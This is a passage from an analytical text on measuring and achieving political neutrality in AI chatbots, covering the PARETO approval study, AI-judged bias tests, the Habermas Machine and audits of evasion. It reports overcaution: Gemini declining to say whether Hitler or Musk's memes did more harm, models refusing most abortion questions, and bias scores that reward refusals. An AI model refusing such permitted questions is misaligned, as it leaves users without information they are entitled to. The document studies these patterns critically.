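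### Choosing from the Pareto frontier

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, give the idea a formal definition. For a given question, let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the two sides' approval scores for an answer y, on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other answer would raise one side's score without lowering the other's. The answer of maximum equal approval is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap,

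|s₁(y) − s₂(y)|.

The following example, with invented scores, concerns whether to raise the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour.

| Answer | Supporters of the rise | Opponents | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the case for | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Both cases, with more detail on low pay | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.11 | Yes |
| Both cases at equal length | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.02 | Yes |
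| Only the case against | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.43 | Yes |
| A refusal | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | No |

The refusal has the smallest gap, but both sides would prefer either of the two-sided answers, so it is not on the frontier. Without the frontier requirement, an answer could win by displeasing both sides equally. Of the four remaining answers, the one that gives both cases equal length has the smallest gap and wins.

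The minimum formula would instead select the answer with more detail on low pay, because its lower score is 0.64 and the equal-length answer's is 0.63. Choosing the equal-length answer for its smaller gap lowers the supporters' score by 0.12 and raises the opponents' by 0.01. The two rules disagree because the table has only five answers. If a writer could produce every version in between, the frontier would cross the line of equal scores at a single point, between 0.64 and 0.65, and both rules would select the answer there.

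Stray and colleagues expect real frontiers to be nearly continuous, since small changes of wording can shift either side's approval slightly. In their data, the choice of rule made little difference.

### The PARETO study

To test the definition, Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues that sharply divide Americans, including abortion, gun control, school vouchers and universal basic income. For each issue, they picked a standard survey question to sort people into two sides by their position instead of by party. On abortion, for example, one side thinks it should be legal in all or most cases and the other thinks it should be illegal in all or most cases.

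They then collected ten questions per issue, nearly all of them lightly edited from real posts on the discussion site Reddit. Some were neutral and others loaded towards one side. GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick answered all 200 questions with minimal instructions. For each question, GPT 5.4 also wrote one answer arguing for the policy, one arguing against it, and a "balanced" answer that gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. This produced 1,600 answers.

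Each of 7,434 Americans stated a position on four randomly chosen issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated their agreement with seven statements about each answer, including "I approve of this AI response", for a total of 208,152 ratings. Scores run from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree", in steps of 0.25. This table gives the average approval from each issue's more conservative and more liberal side.

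| Type of answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues on which it had maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| GPT, conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal case only | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |

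People who disagree strongly about a policy can like the same description of the disagreement. On every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 on both sides. The best answers reached 0.70 on school vouchers and hate speech but scored lower on abortion and healthcare. The balanced answer was on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues and had maximum equal approval on 12. It differed from GPT's default answer only in the instructions the model received, which raised approval by 0.08 among conservatives and lowered it by 0.03 among liberals.

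The scores are averages, so they look more impressive than they are when compared with the approval rates used elsewhere in this field. A score of 0.60 is closer to "neither agree nor disagree" (0.5) than to "agree" (0.75), and 0.68 does not mean that 68% of people approved. Stray and colleagues also averaged each person's answers to all seven statements. For the balanced answers, this average was 0.75 or more in 42% of cases and 0.25 or less in 4%, and more than half fell in between. The balanced answers succeeded partly because very few people disliked them.

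The study also gives more information about types of answer than about individual answers. About 19 raters scored each of the 1,600 answers, roughly nine from each side, which is too few to tell which of two similar wordings is better. The scores above are averages over ten questions per issue and then over the issues.

### What balance costs

A user who can choose between chatbots may prefer one that agrees with them. To estimate how strong that preference is, Stray and colleagues compared each side's approval of the balanced answer with its approval of the answer that argued only for its own view. Conservatives' approval was 0.74 for the one-sided answer and 0.68 for the balanced one, and liberals' was 0.75 and 0.69. Approval of the balanced answer was therefore less than 10% lower on both sides.

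Some losses were much larger than the average. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer, and on moving police funds to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who object to any mention of the other side, because every balanced answer gave each side one paragraph. This is plausible, since one participant wrote that there are not two sides to school vouchers. But paragraphs of similar length can differ in quality, and opponents of abortion may also have found the case for their side weak.

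The fairness ratings are more worrying. Agreement with the statement "This AI response is fair" was at most 2% lower for the balanced answers than for the ones that argued only for the rater's own side. A developer who asked only one side about fairness would therefore be unlikely to discover that an answer was one-sided. Stray's proposal avoids this problem by asking both sides, because approval from opponents is better evidence than approval from allies.

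### Which way the default answers lean

Four of the five models gave default answers that liberals liked better than conservatives did. The gap was largest for GPT, at 0.12. Only Grok's default was nearly even, with an average of 0.60 from conservatives and 0.61 from liberals.

Grok's small average gap is misleading because its liberal leans on issues such as abortion and universal basic income offset its conservative leans on issues such as deportation and taxing the wealthy. Grok's default was on the frontier for only one issue, so on the other 19, another type of answer would have raised one side's approval without lowering the other's. The other models also varied by subject. On school vouchers and hate speech, conservatives approved of most of the default answers more than liberals did.

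Grouping people by issue instead of party made these patterns easier to see. When Stray and colleagues mapped participants' positions, the main dimension was liberal–conservative, but opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with it. Many participants took a liberal position on one issue and a conservative position on another. An evaluation that grouped people only as Democrats and Republicans would have put supporters and opponents of the death penalty together in both groups.

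Approval of the models' answers was also significantly lower when the question itself was politically loaded, so tests that use neutral survey questions probably overstate the models' performance.

### Whether the criterion would favour accurate answers

Stray and colleagues deliberately chose issues of value, asking, for instance, whether people favour carbon taxes rather than whether the climate is changing. The high scores in PARETO therefore show that opponents can approve of the same account of a disagreement about what ought to happen, but they provide no evidence about questions with a correct answer.

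Stray and colleagues expect the criterion to encourage accuracy anyway. People will object to misleading arguments for the other side and to a weak case for their own, so the answer with the most approval from both sides should contain the strongest honest arguments for each. Stray and colleagues describe this as a hypothesis for future work, and PARETO did not test it.

The hypothesis depends on people noticing the misleading arguments. Suppose a balanced answer scores 0.68 on both sides, and a writer adds an impressive but misleading statistic to each side's paragraph. Suppose also that each statistic raises approval by 0.03 among the people whose case it supports. Opponents who spot the problem lower their rating by one step on the scale, or 0.25, and the rest don't react. If a share *d* of each side spots the other side's misleading statistic, both scores change by

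0.03 − 0.25*d*.

If fewer than 12% of readers on each side catch the error, both scores rise and the gap stays at zero, so the criterion would prefer the misleading answer to the honest one. The numbers are invented, but the threshold will be low only if an error lowers approval among readers who catch it much more than it raises approval among the rest. Participants in PARETO were not asked to research the answers they read. In Resnick and colleagues' experiment, people who looked for evidence were much more accurate than people who did not.

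Accuracy would also suffer if one side believed something false, as with the Los Angeles ballot rumour. The county's records showed that Spencer Pratt received votes in every update, but an answer stating this flatly would lose approval from people who believed the rumour. An answer with one paragraph for the rumour and one against it might score better with believers, and well enough with the other side, to have maximum equal approval.

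Stray and colleagues reply that most disputes about facts are really about which sources to trust and how to interpret them, and that most controversial questions also involve values. This may be true of most political arguments, but it doesn't help with those that can be settled by checking the record, where a chatbot could most easily be right.

A comment from PARETO suggests that readers may penalise a model for weighing arguments at all. One participant disliked Claude's answer on birthright citizenship because Claude called the opposing view "deeply difficult to defend". Whether or not that judgement was right, the participant took it as bias. If enough people react this way, a model trained on approval will learn not to say that one argument is much stronger than another, even when it is.

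The criterion works better when people on both sides already know the answer. In 2024, someone asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Adolf Hitler had harmed society more, and it replied that this was for each person to decide. Almost everyone on the left and right would have disapproved of that reply. Answering that Hitler did more harm would have had far more approval on both sides, so maximum equal approval would have selected that answer.

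A simple, direct test would be to plant a false statistic in half of PARETO's balanced answers and measure how much approval falls on each side. Repeating the test with errors that suit one side, both sides or neither would show which kinds of error the criterion detects.

### Fringe views and unequal power

Someone also has to decide which views count as sides. In a 2025 essay, Stray considers whether a chatbot should present the case for a flat Earth. Doing so in every answer about geography would waste readers' time. But if the user believes that the Earth is flat, Stray would include the best arguments for that view, hoping that the user would find the arguments for a round Earth more convincing. If the belief ever became important to a policy debate, other people should probably see the arguments too.

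Stray and colleagues suggest that an answer with room for *k* positions should represent the position of any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population. With room for four positions, the threshold is 25%. The rule depends on how many people hold a position, not on how good their arguments are. In Gallup's latest figures, more than a third of each party believed that crime had risen, so this mistaken view would qualify, while a correct view held by 3% of people would not be guaranteed a place.

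They reply to the objection that repeating a terrible idea will spread it by arguing that an idea with enough supporters to cause a controversy is no longer on the fringe. They add that excluding those supporters from political debate may turn them against democracy. They accept some exceptions, such as incitement to imminent violence. The aim of keeping people within the political process is a reason to represent their views, but it does not imply that an answer should treat those views as equally well supported. Wikipedia describes fringe beliefs while also explaining what experts think of them.

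Stray also points out that someone could attack the system by filling the internet with posts supporting a marginal position, so that a model trained on them overestimates how many people hold it.

Equal approval also treats both sides alike even when one is much more powerful, and critics of this kind of formal equality argue that it preserves existing injustices. Stray and colleagues give three replies. First, less powerful groups are often minorities, and equal approval gives a small side the same weight as a large one. Second, openly favouring one side, even the weaker one, would drive the other to different sources of information. Third, people often disagree about which side is more powerful.

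The first reply holds only when the weaker group forms one of the sides. PARETO divides people by their opinion of a policy. On transgender athletes, for example, the two sides are supporters and opponents of a rule about which teams those athletes may join. Transgender people are a small fraction of the rule's opponents, so weighting the two sides equally does little to increase their influence. The second reply is stronger because it appeals to the system's purpose. Stray and colleagues want at least some AI models that people on every side will use and trust, and they accept that other models may openly take a position.

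### Asking people which way an answer leans

In an earlier study, political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked raters a different question. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then had more than 10,000 Americans judge whether each answer was slanted, and in which direction. Harrison (2025) describes the study in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, an article from Stanford's business school.

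On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. The Democrats' judgement is stronger evidence because they had no partisan reason to say that an answer favoured their own side. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased and of higher quality, and said they were more likely to use the models.

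In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports results from late summer 2025 in which Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable left slant, and Grok's slant was the largest. PARETO, by contrast, found Grok's answers almost evenly balanced. The two studies used different versions of Grok and measured different things. A person can see that an answer leans left and still approve of it, or see no lean and dislike it. Stray and colleagues point out that a refusal may have no slant but get little approval from anyone.

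In Hall's results, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to the answers that people saw as unslanted. This agrees with PARETO's finding that balanced answers lose little approval on average. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, like Stray and colleagues, mostly asked about values, so neither study shows how people react when the unslanted answer is wrong. Hall acknowledges that people may see a correct answer as slanted and an incorrect one as neutral, and thinks some facts and principles should outweigh perceptions of slant.

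### Evaluations that use AI models as judges

Large surveys are expensive, and Hall said in 2025 that companies could not afford to run them regularly. AI companies have therefore turned to evaluations judged by a model.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the company's "paired prompts" method. A model receives two requests on the same subject from opposing political positions, such as requests for persuasive essays for and against a policy. A grader checks whether the two responses match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score for "even-handedness". The grader separately records refusals and whether the responses acknowledge opposing views.

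In November 2025, Anthropic tested models on 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics, with its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

Hall objects that a company should not use its own model to judge its own bias, because a biased model may not recognise its own leanings and the public is unlikely to trust the result. Anthropic also checked its results with other graders. GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness as Sonnet 4.5 in 92% of cases, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other in 85%.

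AI models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may share the same errors, so their higher agreement does not show that they are better judges. Hall reports that AI models' ratings of political bias often differ from those of real Americans. The graders also sometimes disagreed about what counts as even-handed. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral without doing what the user had asked.

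*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* uses a related method to test and train models. The test covers 50 sets of opposing topics, such as socialism and capitalism, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. One AI judge compares the responses to opposing topics for differences in framing and tone, and another rates how helpful each response is. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to make a general attack on Islam and offered a narrower critique instead.

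For the tone part of the training, a model first writes one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer on each topic. The judge then rates where the trained model's answer falls between them on a scale from 1 to 5, and the reward is highest at the midpoint, 3. Training on only about 1,000 prompts considerably changed the results for Qwen3-14B, a small open model.

| Model | Consistency of tone | Helpfulness to both sides |
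|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The trained model's score also rose from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's public set of paired requests, which it had not been trained on. GPT-5.5 scored 90% on the same set but only 38.0% for consistency of tone. How neutral a model appears therefore depends heavily on which kind of difference the judge looks for.

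None of these scores measures whether people on either side would approve of the answers. Grok 4.1 Fast had the best scores of the larger models in this test, but a version of Grok 4.1 had some of the lowest approval in PARETO. A model can treat both sides consistently while giving answers that neither much likes.

The midpoint is also harder to justify than equal approval, because it depends on two texts that an AI model wrote. If the left-leaning text is mild and the right-leaning one extreme, the point halfway between them will be too far to the right. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* acknowledges this risk and adds that the midpoint may not be the position most people would accept. The paper also cites the fact that reward models trained on facts lean left as evidence that developers need to correct bias after other training. But if any of that lean comes from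 being right about disputed facts, moving a model to the midpoint would make it less accurate.

### Neutrality as a matter of degree

All these methods assume that a neutral answer exists or that a model can at least come close to one. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that a model can only come close. A moderate answer is still a political position, and silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even tolerance is a value that some people reject. Developers also train models on text and ratings from people with political views, which makes neutrality harder in practice.

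Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to a single answer: refusing, giving related information without answering directly, presenting all reasonable views, and stating the answer's bias openly. Three apply to a whole system, such as giving every user the same answer whatever their politics. The last applies to the market, where people could choose among models with different leanings.

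Each approximation has a drawback. A refusal is clear and treats both sides alike, but it doesn't help the person asking. Related information can suggest a view. If a user asks what share of a budget schools should receive, and the model only reports that they currently receive 30%, the user may take this as an endorsement of 30%. Presenting all reasonable views, which is roughly what PARETO's balanced answers do, is fair and informative, but it can produce long answers and give a poorly supported view the same standing as a well-supported one.

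This argument also applies to maximum equal approval, because researchers still have to choose the issues, the sides and the wording of the survey, and each choice could favour somebody. But it lets them measure how far an answer falls short and which side is less satisfied. Fisher and colleagues, by contrast, can rank their eight techniques only by broad qualities such as usefulness and fairness.

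They also warn that a model may have to use worse information to stay neutral when one side's sources are less reliable. To limit such problems, they suggest that developers choose a technique for each type of question. "Where can I vote?" needs a direct answer, while a question about abolishing the death penalty calls for several views. Hall similarly argues that models should explain the trade-offs where values conflict but state a conclusion where the evidence is overwhelming. Questions that mix the two are harder to sort. If a user asks whether the police need more money because crime is rising, a model that treats the whole question as one of values might present both sides without mentioning that crime has fallen.

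## Whether seeking common approval makes text vague

A writer who needs the approval of opponents may be safest committing to very little. For example, both sides may more readily approve an answer about police funding if it leaves out the fall in crime. Critics make a similar complaint about the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science, because governments negotiate their wording.

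Invented approval rates show how this could happen. Suppose a user asks whether violent crime fell in the United States in 2025.

| Answer | Side A | Side B | min(p_A, p_B) | Free of false statements? | Answers the question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes. The FBI estimates that it fell by 9.3%." | 85% | 35% | 0.35 | Yes | Yes |
| "Crime is complicated, and the picture differs from place to place." | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | Yes | No |
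| "Yes. The FBI estimates a fall of 9.3%, though police figures miss crimes nobody reports." | 75% | 50% | 0.50 | Yes | Yes |

If the two sides are the same size, the blunt answer and the vague answer both have 60% approval overall. Ranking answers by the lower of the two sides' approval rates selects the vague one. Maximum equal approval also selects it, because both sides approve of it equally and no other answer has higher approval on both sides.

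An accuracy floor would remove answers that fail a test of accuracy before anyone compares their approval. If the floor removes only false answers, the vague answer passes, because it is true, and it still wins. If an answer must also state the correct reply to the question, the vague answer fails, and the one that mentions unreported crime wins because it has the highest minimum approval. Approval would then still decide which of two accurate answers is more acceptable. If the blunt answer were the only accurate one, it would win with 0.35, and a platform with a threshold of 0.40 would show nothing.

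The stricter floor works only where a correct reply exists, so it cannot prevent vague answers to questions of value.

### Vagueness, hedging, omission and refusal

Vagueness is only one way to avoid committing to an answer. The following replies to the same question about crime fail to inform the user for different reasons.

| Kind of evasion | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | "The crime situation has been changing." | Readers can disagree about what it means. |
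| Hedging | "Violent crime may possibly have fallen." | It makes the claim with more doubt than the evidence justifies. |
| Omission | "Police figures miss crimes that nobody reports." | It is true and specific but leaves out the fall. |
| Refusal | "I can't comment on crime trends." | It makes no claim at all. |

A test for hedging, omission or refusal can miss the other two. A program that counts words such as "may" and "possibly" would detect hedging but not omission. It could also miss refusals, which can be blunt. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies how language models turn down requests, found no hedging in the refusals of any of the 16 models it examined.

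Hedging is the only one of the four that can be exactly right, because evidence is sometimes weak. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish false uncertainty (doubt about something the evidence makes clear) from false certainty (confidence that the evidence doesn't support).

False balance is a related fault that can occur in a long, detailed answer. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines it as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. Its example is a passage that accepts that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii but says it is fine for others to keep questioning it. One participant, who saw only one side to the issue, made this kind of complaint about PARETO's balanced answers.

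### Statements written for a whole group

If seeking approval makes text vague, the effect should appear in systems built to win approval from a divided group. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has built two. The earlier one appears in Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, and works as follows:

1. Four or five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads.
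2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model predicts how strongly each person would agree with each candidate, judging only from that person's own opinion.
4. A formula combines the predictions into one score per candidate.
5. The group sees the candidate with the highest score and rates it.

The formula in step 4 comes from welfare economics. If u₁ to uₙ are the predicted agreement scores of n people, then

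W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α)).

The number α sets how much extra weight the least satisfied people get. When α is 0, W is the plain average, and as α grows, W approaches the lowest score in the group, which is what the minimum formula gives. In the crime example with two equal sides, the blunt and vague answers tie at 0.60 when α is 0. The blunt answer falls to 0.55 at α = 1, where the formula becomes a geometric mean, and approaches 0.35 as α grows further. The vague answer stays at 0.60 throughout, so any extra weight on the dissatisfied side favours it.

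Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between the formulas in practice. Ranking by the average did not leave the strongest dissenter less satisfied than ranking by the minimum. On 40.8% of the questions that had split a group, everyone in the group agreed at least somewhat with one or more of the model's statements. Participants rated their favourite statement by the model above their favourite opinion by another member 65% of the time.

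One published example, chosen at random, suggests how the model reached agreement. Three people wrote about speed limits. One wanted lower limits to cut pollution and deaths, another wanted lower limits only in built-up areas, and the third thought the limits were mainly fine. The model wrote that the current limits were appropriate and proposed stricter enforcement near schools and more education about fuel use and pollution. This position is clear, but it leaves out both calls for lower limits and keeps only the side concerns of the people who made them.

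The later system, the Habermas Machine, takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people who argue freely and rationally can come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. It added two things to the 2022 design, a vote and a round of criticism:

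1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model writes many candidate group statements.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
4. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes in an election and returns the leading candidates.
5. The members rank those candidates themselves, and each writes a private criticism of the winner.
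6. The system writes revised statements from the criticisms and the original opinions, and the members vote again.

The election in step 4 uses rankings instead of scores, so nobody can gain influence by exaggerating how much they like or dislike a statement, but it doesn't require approval from both sides. Under the Schulze method, the system's voting rule, a statement that more than half the group ranks first wins, so four people could outvote the fifth. The criticism stage partly corrects this. Tessler and colleagues estimated from the wording of the statements that the first versions gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, equal to the minority's average share of the group. The revised versions gave them 0.36, and participants preferred the revised versions about two-thirds of the time.

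To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a large bonus for writing the statement that the group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time.

The 155 outside readers who also judged the statements found the machine's clearer, more informative and less illogical than the mediators', but saw no difference in how fairly the two summarised the opinions. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, which may have made them look more informative. Group members still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after Tessler and colleagues allowed for length.

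These results count against the idea that a machine seeking approval must write vaguely. But the human mediators were also seeking approval, and could earn a bonus for it, so the experiment shows only that the machine wrote more clearly than amateurs with the same aim. Both might have written more clearly without that aim. Clarity was also judged by impression, since nobody tested whether readers agreed on what the statements implied.

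Neither system checks facts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement, and their trial of a citizens' assembly left out the expert testimony that real assemblies usually hear. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that seeking the endorsement of very large groups might lead to "short, bland statements". It suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the tables ten at a time.

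### Whether vaguer proposals win more support

In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) directly tested for a link between vagueness and common approval. They expected to find one because politicians who agree on a broad goal can use vague wording to put off their dispute over the details.

They define a text as ambiguous to the extent that people disagree about how it applies to particular cases. Their measure, called DELTA, asks each rater whether a policy permits a case and whether it prohibits it. A rater who thinks the policy permits the case counts as 1, a rater who thinks it prohibits the case counts as 0, and one who can't tell counts as 0.5. If x is the average across raters, the disagreement on that case is

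4x(1 − x).

When all 30 raters think the policy permits the case, x is 1 and the disagreement is 0. When 27 think it permits the case and 3 think it prohibits it, x is 0.9 and the disagreement is 0.36. The disagreement is 1 when the raters split evenly or when all of them are unsure. The policy's DELTA score is the average disagreement over all the cases.

Dong and colleagues tried the measure on 20 university rules about speech, which raters applied to real campus controversies. One rule forbade physical violence, while another affirmed the university's "commitment to truth". It is hard to know what the second rule implies for a lecturer who posts an offensive joke.

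Dong and colleagues used language models for larger collections of text because having people judge thousands of cases would cost too much. GPT-5 invented the cases and described a varied set of raters, and a smaller model answered as each rater would.

They then scored the vagueness of statements from four public consultations on Polis. One was about how Taiwan should regulate Uber, and the others were about consumption, housing and energy in Austria's national climate assembly. They measured common approval as min(p_A, p_B) for the two opinion groups Polis had identified. If vagueness helped statements win over both groups, the vaguer ones should have had higher common approval. No consultation showed a stable link in that direction, whichever cutoff the researchers used to exclude statements with few votes. On energy, the vaguer statements tended to have lower common approval.

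Dong and colleagues found a similar result in the Habermas Machine's data, using winning statements from Tessler's citizens' assembly and only groups that had started out divided. Far fewer people strongly agreed with vaguer statements, and more were neutral or only slightly agreed, but the share who disagreed hardly changed. Vague wording seems to have weakened support without reducing opposition, perhaps because neither supporters nor opponents could tell what the proposal would mean in practice.

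The simulated raters are the weakest part of the study. On the university rules, their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.48 with those of real people (1 would mean the same order). Nobody has checked them against people on the Polis or Habermas statements, and they saw the Polis statements in English machine translation. A noisy measure can hide a real effect. If ambiguity, as people judge it, had a true correlation of 0.30 with common approval, and the errors in the simulated scores were unrelated to approval, the measured correlation would be about 0.30 × 0.48, or 0.14. In a sample of 100 statements, chance can easily move a correlation by 0.2 in either direction. The four samples had between 63 and 133 statements, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from vagueness, though probably not a large one.

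The study is also observational. Vague statements may differ from precise ones in length, tone or quality of thought, and any of these could affect how much approval they get.

These results weaken the claim that vaguer proposals win more support across divides, but they don't cover factual answers. DELTA only works on text that permits or rules out some action, and Dong and colleagues removed 27 statements from the Taiwanese data because they described facts instead of making proposals. The incentives may also differ, since a vague proposal leaves opponents worrying about what the government will do, while a vague reply about last year's crime rate contains nothing they would mind accepting.

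The results also don't show what would happen if a developer trained a model to maximise approval. Polis participants wrote to express their opinions, and many of the vague comments were probably just poor ones. A trained model could find wording that is both vague and attractive, the bland style that the proposers of RLCF expect. The Habermas Machine does select statements for approval, but Dong and colleagues compared its winning statements only with one another. Comparing the winners with the candidates they beat would show whether selecting for approval favours vaguer text, and comparing them with the human mediators' statements would show whether the machine or the mediators wrote more ambiguously.

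If readers resemble language models, they can't be relied on to notice ambiguity at a glance. Dong and colleagues wrote some policies in loose language that every rater would apply in the same way, and others in precise-sounding language that depended on a contested term. When they asked a language model simply to rate how ambiguous each policy was, it ranked them in nearly the reverse of the correct order. A developer who used a model to screen out vague answers might therefore keep the ambiguous ones.

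### What chatbots do on disputed facts

Evidence on factual questions comes mostly from tests of existing models. These models learned from many kinds of ratings, but no one is known to have trained them to satisfy both political sides. The tests therefore show only how much the models already evade questions.

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. In most conversations, a scripted user revealed a political opinion, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda counted any reply that took no position as a refusal, including replies that only described both sides. On whether abortion should be legal, GPT-5.5 refused in 7% of its replies, and the other five systems refused in 76% to 100%. On climate change, the usual reply stated the scientific consensus as fact, and five of the six systems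 held to it whatever the user believed. Grok was the exception and conceded the most to sceptics.

The systems therefore evaded questions of value far more than questions with well-supported answers. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) found a similar pattern when it asked models for a yes or no. The models gave balanced replies instead in at most 11% of cases under any condition, and usually in none. This tendency was clearest on abortion and LGBT rights.

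Sceptical users do not necessarily make a model more evasive. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, gave three small open models questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution while varying how sceptical the user sounded. Cheon measured hedging and assertion mainly by counting characteristic phrases across 135,000 replies. None of the models responded to scepticism with false balance. On climate change, Llama used about three times as many phrases asserting the consensus when the user sounded strongly sceptical as when the user sounded neutral. Qwen softened its tone but kept its position, and Mistral's replies hardly changed.

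Llama's results included two warning signs. It corrected vaccine myths slightly less firmly when the user was sceptical, although it corrected climate myths more firmly. And as the user grew more sceptical about climate change over five turns, Llama's statements of fact became weaker while its corrections of myths became stronger. All three models are small and old by current standards, so the results may not carry over to the chatbots most people use.

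Peters and colleagues gave three models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, evidence about the parties in the 2025 German and Dutch elections and asked them a factual question: what is each party's position? In the German test, the models scored an average of 97% for faithfulness, impartiality and calibrated confidence when the evidence was clear, which leaves little room for needless hedging. The average fell to 80% when the evidence was contradictory.

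The models did tone down the parties' language, GPT-5.4 most of all, which resembles the feared blandness. A voter who reads such a summary may learn which side a party is on but still think the party is more moderate than it is.

It seems rare for a model to give no answer at all to a request for facts. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) sent 37,500 such requests to a range of models and got no usable response to 95 of them. About 70% of those failures concerned the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and all of the failures on that topic came from two models made by Mistral. That pattern suggests deliberate avoidance, though *ConsistencyAI* could not rule out another cause.

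Confident errors may be a larger problem than vagueness on current events. In 2026, Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum also found the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors. A minimum standard that tested only for vagueness would have passed those answers because they were specific.

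The way researchers score evasion could encourage more of it. Timoneda points out that bias tests usually place a refusal at the midpoint of the scale. A system that refuses every question about abortion then looks as neutral as one that always gives a balanced answer, or one that tells liberals and conservatives what each wants to hear. Training a model to do well on such a test would reward refusals. Approval ratings from both sides don't reward refusals in this way, but no study has yet measured whether people mark down a fluent, vague answer to a factual question when a precise one would displease their side.

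## The Congressional Budget Office, the IPCC and adversarial collaboration

Community Notes and maximum equal approval both ask opponents to judge finished statements, so people can reject a statement because they dislike it, whatever the evidence. Opponents can instead agree, for example, on who will decide the answer or how to test it. The table compares Community Notes with three arrangements that try to produce facts opposed parties will take seriously.

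| Arrangement | Who has to agree | To what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | Leaders of the House and Senate | Who runs the office | Before it estimates anything |
| Summaries by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Member governments, with the scientists' consent | Each sentence | After scientists have weighed the evidence |
| Adversarial collaboration | The researchers in dispute | A test | Before they collect the data |
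| Community Notes | Raters with opposing viewpoints | Each note | After someone has written it |

### Agreeing on a referee

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what bills would cost and how large the federal deficit will be. Congress generally uses the CBO's projections to enforce budget rules, even when members dispute the numbers.

Under the U.S. Code (2024), the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate appoint CBO's director after hearing from both chambers' budget committees. They must choose "without regard to political affiliation". Each term lasts four years, and the current one ends on 3 January 2027. According to CBO, a director may serve again or stay on until a successor arrives. It also says directors have a firm tradition of keeping existing staff.

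The law doesn't require the minority party's consent, so a party that leads both chambers can appoint the director alone. When Phillip Swagel became director in 2019, Democrats led the House and Republicans the Senate, so leaders of both parties had to accept the choice. When one party leads both chambers, agreement between the parties on a director depends on custom. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Budget Office* (2015) cites media reports that informal practices govern the selection.

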